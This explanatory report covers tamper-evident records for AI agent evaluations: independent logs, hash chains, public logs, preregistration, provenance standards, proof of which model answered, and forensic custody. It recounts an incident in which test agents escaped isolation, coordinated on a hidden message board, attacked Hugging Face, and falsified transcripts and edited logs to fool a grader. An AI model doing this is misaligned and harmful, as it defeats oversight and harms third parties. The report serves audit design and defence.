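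A few outside evaluators do get the full text. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5, released in August 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the raw reasoning through OpenAI's API under a confidentiality agreement. Access during a test does not ensure that the traces will still exist when an auditor asks for them a year later. The agreement for such a test should therefore specify who will store the raw text, for how long, and who may ask to see it.

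## Can the tested agent alter its own record?

A full transcript with careful grading and readable reasoning can still mislead an auditor if part of it is false. Evaluators, developers and agents can all falsify records. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI falsified parts of their own transcripts, and investigators later had to use those transcripts as evidence.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

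Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents found another way to produce correct answers, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for it. According to METR, OpenAI had set up no such check. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about changing their transcripts always aimed to trick this imagined grader, not a human reader. An agent can therefore spoil an auditor's evidence without planning to deceive auditors, if it is trying to pass the test and believes that its transcript will affect the grade.

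### At least 96 falsified transcripts

METR found clear evidence of falsified tool results in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. Most of the transcripts it examined came from a search for agents that had used the message board, where agents worked together on falsification, so the 7% can't be applied to evaluation runs in general. If no other agents falsified results, the share across all the runs OpenAI launched would be below 1%.

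The true share among the transcripts METR examined is probably higher than 7%, because the language model that searched them missed some cases METR knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board.

All the falsifications METR found were small tests, and obvious to anyone who read that part of the transcript. In one, the transcript shows a different word from the one the command should have printed. These tests did not overturn METR's account of the attack, but they weakened the assumption that a recorded result is what the command produced. A search is also most likely to find the obvious cases. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, and it argues that more ambitious falsification would have left some intermediate attempts behind. That argument is reasonable, but METR does not rule out that it missed some.

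The investigators first learned on their third visit to OpenAI that agents had succeeded in falsifying results. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

Many agents also edited log files they could reach on their own machines. Those edits did not change the transcripts METR read, because a separate mechanism had written the transcripts. However, separate logging could not prevent the transcripts from including a result that was already false when it was logged.

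### The investigators' evidence and its gaps

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the incident. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

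The first set of transcripts was very incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and its own larger check suggested that the selection held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI then used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

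When METR repeated the test on the larger set, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. METR concludes that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. The test also does not cover agents that joined the attack without using the board.

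Five of the six partial matches exposed gaps in the transcripts. Three messages were written after their author's transcript had ended, and two came from periods erased from the transcript when the agent's machine restarted. Nobody could have measured these losses from the transcripts alone. METR estimates that its transcripts contain a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

The message archive is also open to some doubt, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw them succeed, and it thinks significant alteration is unlikely. However, it had no transcripts from July 19, when alteration would have been easier. OpenAI would have avoided this doubt by continuously copying the messages to storage that the agents could not reach.

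The transcripts also lacked a time for each action and gave only approximate start and end times. METR estimated the action times from moments when an agent saw the current time, and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were mostly accurate, but one falsification seemed to have happened before the message board existed, and METR could not tell whether the estimated time, the order of the transcript or the label was wrong.

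Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people could only spot-check. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and it once reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, METR says it cannot rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. METR noticed no specific lie but is not confident that it would have.

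### Where OpenAI and METR disagree

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's. METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and the agreed scope did not include checking OpenAI's claims.

OpenAI and METR's most important disagreement is about the falsified results. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record, if the two groups examined different attempts, or if OpenAI means that nobody changed the logs after they were written, even though some results were false from the start. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing one of the 96 transcripts with the log a monitor would have received for the same run.

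OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, but METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. In METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. The grader was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. A model assigned these labels, and METR had no time to check them carefully. Both motives were clearly present, but their relative importance is less certain.

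The two reports even give different counts for one discovery of Hugging Face credentials. METR mentions two working credentials, and OpenAI mentions 14. OpenAI's count is probably more reliable, because METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack.

It is also unclear what survives from the weeks before the attack. METR writes that a server replacement on July 6 erased the messages on an earlier board, but OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline the day before. The new server may have started empty while the old messages remained in storage. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement, so there may be evidence from this period that it never examined.

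The evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack is much stronger, because it comes from two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, after the company had detected the intrusion itself. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation.

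Readers can check less of OpenAI's account than of Hugging Face's. OpenAI left out the exact prompt, any code and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's later technical account included code and evidence from its systems.

### How independent was the investigation?

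Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that three people had only six days to analyze more than a thousand long transcripts, and that they relied on help from a model that had been involved in the incident. The investigators accept much of this. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so heavily on AI. The investigators also had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. They therefore could not restart it from a recorded decision.

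Jackson and Ford's main objection is that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that, in some decisions about wording and redactions, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its findings, but readers can't tell how much this concern affected the report.

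To OpenAI's credit, it invited the investigators back twice and gave them data that exposed weaknesses in their earlier drafts. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, so the two-day investigation first planned would have produced a seriously incomplete account. METR's Ajeya Cotra argues that outsiders should not have to depend on companies volunteering such access.

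### A log within the agent's reach is testimony

The value of a log that the agent can influence depends on whether the agent left it accurate. In the invented office evaluation, the program that records file changes runs inside the sandbox. An agent that uses the administrator's password may be able to stop that program or change its output. The record would then be least reliable in the runs where the agent breaks the rule. If auditors have only this program's output and it shows no violations, they can't tell whether the agent never used the password or used it and hid the evidence.

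An evaluator therefore needs records made outside the agent's control, preferably in several places:

| Source | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | What the model received and wrote, including its tool requests | Whether a tool result was true |
| Tool host, outside the sandbox | Which tool calls arrived and what came back | Activity of programs already running in the sandbox |
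| Network gateway | Which systems the sandbox contacted, and when | Actions inside the sandbox; usually the content of encrypted traffic |
| Environment | The state of files, databases and accounts before and after the run | The order of events; changes that the agent later reversed |

OpenAI's experience supports keeping records of the infrastructure as well as transcripts. Its alerts came from unusual network activity on June 27, an outage on July 5 and unusual account activity on July 19. It has since added monitoring of networks, accounts and host machines. But staff also have to act on the alerts. OpenAI staff traced the June alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and decided they did not need to stop it.

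To compare the records, the evaluator needs a common clock and an identifier, assigned outside the sandbox, for each tool request. A program can then check that every request matches a call at the tool host, and vice versa. It can also compare the result the tool host sent with the one the model received, and look for network connections and file changes that no recorded call explains.

Suppose the transcript of run 137 contains no administrator login, but the office server recorded one at 10:42. If the gateway recorded a connection from run 137's sandbox to that server at that time, the transcript is probably incomplete or false. If it recorded none, the auditor should look for another user or a clock error. The agent's statement that it did not log in is not enough to decide between these explanations.

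A mismatch does not prove that an agent lied. Some of the gaps METR found came from machine restarts, and ordinary software faults can also lose entries. Evaluators can measure how often the records disagree in harmless test runs, then investigate runs with more mismatches than that, or different kinds. They should also plant a few false results to check whether the comparison detects them.

The records must also be independent, so that a failure in one doesn't affect the others. Four logs on a server that the agent can administer give little more protection than one. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over parts of the company's own infrastructure, so they might have been able to access even a log on another machine. Each recorder should have its own credentials and immediately send entries to storage that the sandbox can't change. Hashes and signatures can reveal later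 changes to those entries, but not whether an entry was accurate when it was recorded.

### HarnessAudit as a worked design

HarnessAudit, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, is designed to collect evidence only through channels that agents can't manipulate or anticipate. It has 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and office work.

In HarnessAudit, a file defines each task's goal, tools, starting data and judging rules. The agents see the goal, their roles and their tools, but not the judging rules. During the run, HarnessAudit appends each tool call and each message between agents to a log, without rewriting earlier entries. Most tasks use simulated services that keep their data in a database, and HarnessAudit saves the environment's state before and after the run. In software tasks, it keeps the files the agents worked on.

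The system loads the hidden rules only after the run. A fixed program then looks for use of forbidden tools, use of the right tool on the wrong record, messages to the wrong recipient and disclosure of protected information. Other checks use the final database, the files or software tests to decide whether the agents completed the task. Because the evidence stays on disk, another auditor can repeat the grading without running the agents again.

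Suppose an agent must refund order 481 but refunds order 418 and reports success. The log contains the refund call with the wrong order number, and the hidden rule contains the right one. The final database separately shows which customer received the money. If the database contained a refund that was missing from the log, the auditor would know the log was incomplete.

For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, the log is less independent than its design suggests, because HarnessAudit builds it from session files that these harnesses write themselves. HarnessAudit adds entries in order and doesn't rewrite them, but an agent that could alter the session files before HarnessAudit reads them could still put false entries into the log. The risk is greatest in the software tasks, where agents edit real files and run real programs. Auditors could check the session files against a separate log kept at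 the tool host.

Comparing the database before and after a run also can't reveal whether the agent read a forbidden record, because reading a record doesn't change it. This gap matters because, in most of the configurations that Liu and colleagues tested, agents complied least with the limits on access to resources such as customer records. To catch these reads, the service that holds the records would have to log every read itself, in a place the agent cannot write to.

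## How can a reader tell that records were not altered or left out?

Even when an agent cannot write to the storage that holds its records, human administrators can. Someone at the company that built the office agent could change the grade of run 137, delete an embarrassing tool call or leave out a bad batch of runs. Cryptography makes later changes to a record easy to detect, but detecting missing records depends much more on how the company organised the evaluation before it began.

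### From one hash to a public log

SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, computes a 32-byte hash from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Suppose the company gives an auditor the hash of run 137's transcript in March and the transcript itself in September. If the auditor hashes the transcript and gets the same 32 bytes, the transcript has not changed since March. The hash is much less useful if the company keeps it only beside the transcript, because anyone who edits the transcript can then replace the hash too.

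The harness can protect a transcript with a hash chain, in which each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a run has 60 entries and someone changes entry 20. Its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 21. Correcting entry 21 changes that entry's hash, which breaks the link to entry 22, and so on to the end. An auditor therefore needs only the original hash of entry 60 to detect a change, deletion or insertion anywhere in the run. But if nobody outside the company holds that hash, a forger can change an entry and recalculate the whole chain almost instantly. The forger could even cut off the end without recalculating anything, because the first 40 entries of a valid chain also form a valid chain.

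A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without handling all the others. Suppose the company expands its evaluation to 1,024 runs. It hashes each run's record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 512. Another round leaves 256, and after ten rounds one hash remains. The company publishes this hash, called the root.

To prove that run 137 belongs to the set, the company supplies the record and ten more hashes. The auditor hashes the record and combines the result with the first of the ten, which is the hash of the run paired with run 137. The auditor then combines that result with the second, which covers the neighbouring pair, and continues up the tree. If the last result equals the published root, the record is in the set. The ten hashes are 320 bytes, and a proof for a million records would need only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. But the root covers only the records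 that the company put in the tree, so if the company carried out 1,100 runs and included 1,024, every proof would still succeed.

A digital signature shows who issued the root. The company signs the root with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the private key can't issue a false root in the company's name, and the company can't easily deny having signed a root. But anyone who steals the key can forge signatures. The company can also sign a different root whenever it likes, so a signature is less effective against changes made by the company than against forgery by outsiders.

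The company could also sign a root today and date it last March. A trusted timestamp prevents this. The company sends the root hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the transcripts. The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, so a record timestamped before an incident can't have been written in response to it. It does not prove that the record was new or that it was the only version. The company could have three versions timestamped and later produce the most flattering one. To show that a run took place after a certain moment, the harness can add to the record a random number that a public source has just released.

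A public append-only log exposes competing versions of the same records. Browser makers already require such logs for the certificates that identify websites. Sigstore keeps a similar log for signatures on open-source software, and Nian and colleagues suggest it as a model for logging agents' actions. The log operator keeps all entries in a growing Merkle tree and regularly signs its root and size. One short proof shows that an entry is in the tree, and another shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. If the company submits three roots for the same evaluation, anyone who reads the log can see all three.

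A dishonest operator could still show the auditor one tree and everyone else another. To prevent this, outside organisations act as witnesses. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that the new tree extends the last one it signed. Suppose a reader accepts a root only with signatures from four of five witnesses. Two conflicting trees would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

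### One clean batch out of five

Even a log with honest witnesses contains only what the company submits. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 5% of runs, and the company tests it in batches of 20. The chance that a batch contains no violation is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the company tests five batches, the chance of at least one clean batch is

1 − (1 − 0.36)⁵ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

The company can then report 20 runs without a violation, although its 100 runs would contain about five violations on average. It can also hash, sign, timestamp and publish the clean batch, and an auditor who checks all of this will find nothing wrong. Engineers may do much the same thing without intending to deceive anyone if they adjust the harness after each bad batch and keep the last result.

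Larger batches are less likely to be clean by luck. At the same 5% rate, only about one in 28,500 batches of 200 runs would have no bad runs. But a company can still report a clean batch by deleting the bad runs, about ten in a batch of 200, and reporting the other 190.

Registration guards against both methods. Before the first run, the company submits a plan to a public log. The plan should specify the task set, the model and its settings, the harness, the number of runs, the grading rules, and the conditions for stopping early or excluding a run. Since 2005, leading medical journals have similarly required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. If the company registers five batches and reports one, readers can ask about the other four.

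The company should also number every run in advance, log the start of each one before the agent acts, and account for every number afterwards. In the office evaluation, 192 completed runs, five crashes and three aborted runs add up to 200. The company also needs evidence for the reason it gives when a run doesn't finish. An engineer who sees a run going badly could abort it and blame the folder settings, and only the partial transcript would reveal this.

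In Gao's AgentEval experiment, two of the 32 planned runs stopped early because an agent reused a request key with different contents. Gao kept both errors in the record and ran no replacements. Of the 30 completed runs, 23 passed, two failed and five remained undecided. The pass rate is therefore between 77%, if all five undecided runs count as failures, and 93%, if they all count as passes. Treating the two interrupted runs the same way widens the range to between 72% and 94%. These ranges show readers how much the missing outcomes could change the pass rate.

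A company could run several batches privately and register the evaluation only after getting a batch it liked, and registration would not reveal the others. Including a newly released random number in each record, as described above, stops the company from presenting old runs as new. But the company could still start five copies of run 1 at the same moment and keep only the best.

To detect altered or missing records, a reader needs an independent count of the work done. Gao reports that the experiment made 93 requests to model providers, and an auditor could compare such a total with the providers' bills. When a developer tests its own model, both totals come from the same company, so the auditor needs access to the server's usage records or has to run the evaluation on the auditor's own machines.

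### Two draft formats for agent logs

*Verifiable Operations Ledger and Trace (VOLT) Protocol* (Cowles, 2026) and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) propose standard formats for tamper-evident agent logs. Cowles and Sharif submitted them in early 2026 as Internet-Drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit such a draft, and each version expires within six months. These two were due to expire on 1 and 29 September 2026. Cowles labelled VOLT experimental. Sharif wanted Agent Audit Trail to become a formal standard, but the IETF listed it as an individual draft that had not entered any route to publication. A company that follows either draft can't claim to meet an IETF standard.

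Both formats link a run's entries in a SHA-256 chain. They also prescribe exactly how to write each entry before hashing it, because two programs might otherwise order the same fields differently and get different hashes. VOLT packages the chain with a summary listing the number of entries and the first and last hashes. If someone later changes "denied" to "approved" in one entry, the checking program reports a mismatch.

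Neither format numbers the runs. Each run gets an essentially random identifier and its own chain, so someone could delete a whole run without leaving a visible gap. An evaluator using either format would still need a separate, numbered register of runs.

Both drafts make signatures optional, and their signing schemes have some weaknesses. Cowles writes that signatures eliminate the risk of someone rewriting the whole chain, but this holds only if the forger doesn't have the signing key. VOLT also leaves the time of signing out of the signed message, so someone could change that time without invalidating the signature. Sharif has each record signed with the agent's own private key. If that key is in the sandbox, an agent that misbehaves may be able to sign false entries, so keeping the key on the tool host would be safer. For higher-risk settings, Cowles also recommends signatures from two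 separate components, such as the software that directs the agent and the machine that runs its tools.

The two formats also leave out most of what an evaluator wants to read. Sharif's records contain hashes of the tool inputs, tool results and reasoning, but not the text. The first version of VOLT records details such as a tool's name, exit status and running time, and can store cleaned-up output in separate files. It also forbids storing passwords, so it would remove the administrator's password from the tool result in run 137, even though the judge needs to know that the agent saw it. These rules make sense for a live product that handles private data, but an evaluator using invented data should keep the full text elsewhere and use the hashes to show that it hasn't changed.

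### How strong is the protection?

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Level | Protection | Who could still falsify the log unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone who can write to it |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them | Anyone who controls the storage |
| 2 | Hash chain | Anyone who can rewrite the whole chain and every copy of its final hash |
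| 3 | Digital signatures | Anyone with the signing key, including the company |

Nian and colleagues define the levels, but the last column is an inference from the attacks described above. The scale does not include outside timestamps or public logs, so a record can reach level 3 without anyone outside the company having seen its hash. It also covers only the records that exist, so the clean batch chosen from five could earn the highest level.

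Few systems reach even level 2. Of the earlier works that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Speed does not seem to be the obstacle. In a test of 1,000 consecutive tool calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the time to write signed, hash-chained records. At that rate, a run with 1,000 tool calls would take about eight seconds longer. For one call in 100, the delay was longer than 23.1 milliseconds. These figures cover the whole process of intercepting a call, including the check against company policy, so the time needed to protect the log alone is unknown.

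An evaluator can't add this protection retroactively. For example, a hash of OpenAI's copy of the message archive could reveal later changes to the copy, but not anything the agents altered before OpenAI made it.

### Linking a result to its inputs

An auditor also needs to know that a score came from the recorded transcripts, harness and rubric. Hashes alone do not establish those links. When Gao altered 48 copies of the evidence from six runs, checks that compared only hashes missed 36 faults because the files were intact but the links between them were wrong.

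Software developers and publishers already have standards for recording provenance, the history of where something came from and how people made it:

| Standard | What it does | Use in an agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Links the steps in making a piece of software through signed statements with hashes of the inputs and outputs | The closest fit: running, filtering and grading can each be a step |
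| SLSA | Defines levels of assurance for how someone built a piece of software | The harness, the scoring program and the sandbox image, but not the runs |
| SCITT | Registers signed statements in a verifiable log and issues receipts | Test plans, Merkle roots and final results |
| W3C PROV | Supplies a vocabulary for what produced what, and who was responsible | Describing the links, but not protecting them |
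| C2PA | Attaches a signed history to an image, recording or document | Screenshots, screen recordings and the final report, but not large logs |

With in-toto, the company could first sign a plan listing the required steps and who may perform each. The statement for the first step would contain the hashes of the task set, harness and sandbox image as inputs, and the hashes of the 200 run records as outputs. The statement for grading would list those 200 records and the rubric as inputs. If someone removed eight records between the two steps, the outputs of the first would no longer match the inputs of the second. If someone skipped a required step, such as human review of disputed grades, the check would fail because that step's statement would be missing. The evaluators would still have to agree on what else each statement must contain, such as the judge's version or the reason a run stopped.

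SLSA's third build level requires that the steps that build the software have no access to the key that signs the provenance. Evaluators could apply the same rule to agent evaluations by keeping the signing key out of the sandbox.

SCITT, from the IETF, fits the register of planned runs well. The company signs a statement, and a log service checks the statement against the service's rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. An auditor can later use the receipt to confirm that the company registered its plan. The receipt does not mean that the service checked whether the statement is true.

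PROV, from the web standards body W3C, describes how things, activities and responsible parties relate. It could show which judge produced a grade and from which transcript, but anyone can edit a PROV file unless another method protects it. PROV also uses the word "agent" for any responsible person, organisation or program, so an evaluation record should make clear whether "agent" has this meaning or refers to the AI agent being evaluated.

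### Which model answered?

A complete, unaltered record may still contain the wrong model name, because when an evaluator tests a hosted model, the log contains only the name the provider reported. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers receive. If the two differ, a safety case may rest on tests of a model that customers don't use.

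One approach is to save compact hashes of some of the intermediate values that a model computes, as described in *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). TopLoc uses locality-sensitive hashing, in which similar values give similar results, because rounding differs between machines and an ordinary hash changes completely if one number changes slightly. A checker runs the same text through the expected model and compares the results. This requires a copy of the model, so it suits open-weight models and auditors whom the developer trusts with its weights.

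Another approach uses secure hardware, in which the processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area and signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running there. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how an auditor compares this certificate with the published fingerprint of the source code. Public logs keep the certificates, so an auditor can check later what was running on a given day. The certificate can establish which model ran, as well as which program ran it, only if the attested code also checks the hash of the weights when it loads them.

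Evaluators can already use this hardware, but it has sometimes been misleadingly reassuring. Miller describes a provider that left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and attackers got in through a system outside the protected area. At another provider, the hardware worked, but an attacker exploited a flaw in the software running inside it. An accurate certificate would have correctly identified that software even though it was flawed. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers use, from 2025.

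According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the stated protection of Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used to run AI models, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a concern when auditing a developer that runs its own servers, because the developer has physical access to the chips.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that someone did a calculation correctly, without relying on the hardware or seeing the secret numbers in the calculation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds it to one exact set of weights. After the model answers, the provider writes the model's calculations as a large set of equations and commits to the values in them. The checker tests the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

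Such proofs were long too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than running the model normally, and proposed checks that need less computation, based on techniques for keeping data private. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the gap was once many orders of magnitude, but that several groups have been closing it over the last two years.

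In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which reduces the cost considerably. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec gives the main costs:

| Part of the process | Cost |
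|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Processor time compared with running the model | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |

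*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous system to prove this model's output took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast, though the two tests may have used different hardware.

For agents, the length limit is a bigger obstacle than speed. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). An agent's instructions and tool definitions alone can exceed that, and the harness also resends the conversation at every step. According to noze, another system, Attestable, reportedly produced proofs for a 16,000-token sequence on a smaller model. As of August 12, however, nobody outside could rerun that test or review the method's security.

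Suppose each of the office evaluation's 200 runs contained 50 model calls, and every call fitted within 1,024 tokens, which is unlikely. Proving all 10,000 calls would take one H100 about 26 hours. The proofs would take up 188 GB, and checking them one after another would take 47 hours.

A random sample would take much less time to prove and check. Razzaq reports that FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has answered, so the auditor could wait until the end to choose which calls to test. The company would first publish a Merkle root covering the text of all 10,000 calls, and the auditor would then pick 100. Proving those would take about 16 minutes, and checking them about 28. If a different model had answered 5% of the calls, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The company would have to keep the weights until the auditor had finished.

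Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish the protocol's security, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The program that produces the protocol's proofs has not been formally checked. That is less worrying, because a sound checking program would reject a false proof whatever produced it. However, a fault in the program that produces the proofs could still reveal something about the weights.

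A proof also covers only one exact set of weights. Anthropic tested a version of Maverick that stores its weights in four bits each, but measured normal speed with an eight-bit version. If a company evaluated the four-bit version and sold the eight-bit one, the proofs from the evaluation would not apply to the product. The evaluation record should therefore include the commitment, so that an auditor can compare it with the one for the deployed model. The harness, the tools and any safeguards outside the model need separate evidence.

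### Whether the first entry was true

Cowles writes that VOLT provides "tamper evidence", not truth, and the same limit applies to every method described here. Suppose a faulty monitor on the office network missed an administrator login during run 137. The harness could add the monitor's report to a hash chain, the company could sign it, an outside service could timestamp it, and five honest witnesses could sign the public log containing it. The auditor would have excellent evidence that the monitor reported no login, even though one occurred.

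## What do forensics, laboratories and financial auditors require of evidence?

Hashes and signatures can show that a record has not changed, but not who held it or what they did with it. Police forces, chemical laboratories and accounting firms have worked on that problem for decades. Laboratories are the closest match to AI developers because they often keep the records of tests that their clients' products depend on.

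### From a seized disk to 200 runs

Forensic examiners rely on a chain of custody, a record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 covers how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve digital evidence, where "collect" means taking a device away and "acquire" means copying its data. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes much the same process.

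When police seize a suspect's computer, an examiner works out where the relevant data might be, copies it, and checks that the copy and the original have the same hash. The examiner then studies only the copy, while the original stays in secure storage. A log lists everyone who handled the evidence, what they did and when. NIST advises keeping evidence when it is unclear whether it will be needed.

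In the office evaluation, the company should identify its sources before the first run. They include the harness, the model server, the network gateway, the sandbox, the judge, and the messages in which engineers discussed the three runs they aborted. NIST ranks sources by their likely value, the effort needed to copy them, and their volatility (how easily the data could disappear). By that standard, the five crashed runs come first, because a harness may delete a sandbox as soon as the run ends.

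A sandbox is often just a program on a shared server, so there is usually no device to take away and the company has to copy the sandbox's disk instead. A forensic image is an exact copy of every bit, and Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) note in *Digital Evidence Preservation* that it includes deleted text and other data that users can't see. A copy of the project folder contains only the files that are still there. A forensic image might have helped the judge that could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, although deleted data does not always survive.

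Guttman and colleagues recommend hashing evidence as close to collection as possible and storing the hash where the people handling the evidence can't change it. The harness could therefore hash each record when the run ends and send the hash straight to the auditor. A later mismatch could come from forgery or from a single damaged bit on a disk, so it would not by itself make the record worthless. An intact backup can replace a damaged file. If the company has also hashed the file in blocks, the auditor can see which blocks are suspect and still use the rest.

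The custody log for run 137 might look like this:

| Date | Person or program | Action | Hash of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Harness | Sent the transcript to the archive | Sent to the auditor |
| 4 March | Judge | Graded a copy as a violation | Matches |
| 5 March | Engineer | Read a copy; changed the grade to a pass and gave a reason | Matches |
| 9 September | Auditor | Received a copy | Matches |

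A log with one entry per search would be more useful than one with a line for each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, which nobody could read. Each entry would give the program and its version, the person who started the search, and a list of the transcripts it covered.

### When the suspect holds the camera

Police control the copying of a seized disk, even if the suspect wrote everything on it. In an agent evaluation, the developer, which hopes for a good result, designs the test, sets up the logging, runs the agent and stores the log. One weakness in the chain of custody that Guttman and colleagues list is that evidence can be changed before it is hashed. The developer has more opportunity to do this than anyone else, and the change would not appear in the custody log.

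The closest match in police work is body-camera footage, which can become evidence about the officers who record it. Guttman and colleagues recommend sending a copy to the evidence unit as soon as possible, before the camera records over it, together with any hash the camera produced. An evaluator could similarly send each transcript to an outside archive as soon as the run ends. Copying doesn't help if an officer never switched the camera on, and a company could likewise run a batch without logging it. Only a plan registered in advance and an independent count of the work would reveal the unlogged batch.

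Developers know when each test will happen, so they can arrange to preserve evidence beforehand, which detectives usually can't. NIST recommends turning on logging in advance and forwarding copies to secure central servers, where unauthorised users can't tamper with them.

### How a US court would treat the records

Suppose the office agent opens a customer's real payroll folder. The customer sues, and its lawyers want to use the evaluation records to show that the company knew of the risk. They must first authenticate the records, which means giving the court enough evidence to find that each record is what they claim it is. Under *Rule 901*(b)(9), they can do this by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. For the network log, an engineer could testify about how the gateway records connections.

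Since December 2017, two rules have allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace that witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a security system's entry and exit records, and Rule 902(14) covers digital copies, such as the contents of a hard drive. Both examples come from Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*. According to JD Supra, a copy under Rule 902(14) must have the same hash as the original.

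LexBlog gives the example of a Rule 902(13) certificate for a computer's record that someone plugged in a USB device. The certificate would have to describe how the operating system records the connection, why that process is accurate, and how the printout reflects what the computer stored.

Applied to the office evaluation, the rules would probably work as follows:

| Record | Likely route into evidence | Question left open |
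|---|---|---|
| Network log | Witness under 901(b)(9) or certificate under 902(13) | Did the gateway miss any connections? |
| Copy of run 137's transcript | 902(14) for the copy; 901(b)(9) or 902(13) for the log itself | Were the tool results true when the harness logged them? |
| The judge's verdict on run 137 | Rule 702, on expert testimony, if an expert relies on the verdict | Is the judge accurate? |

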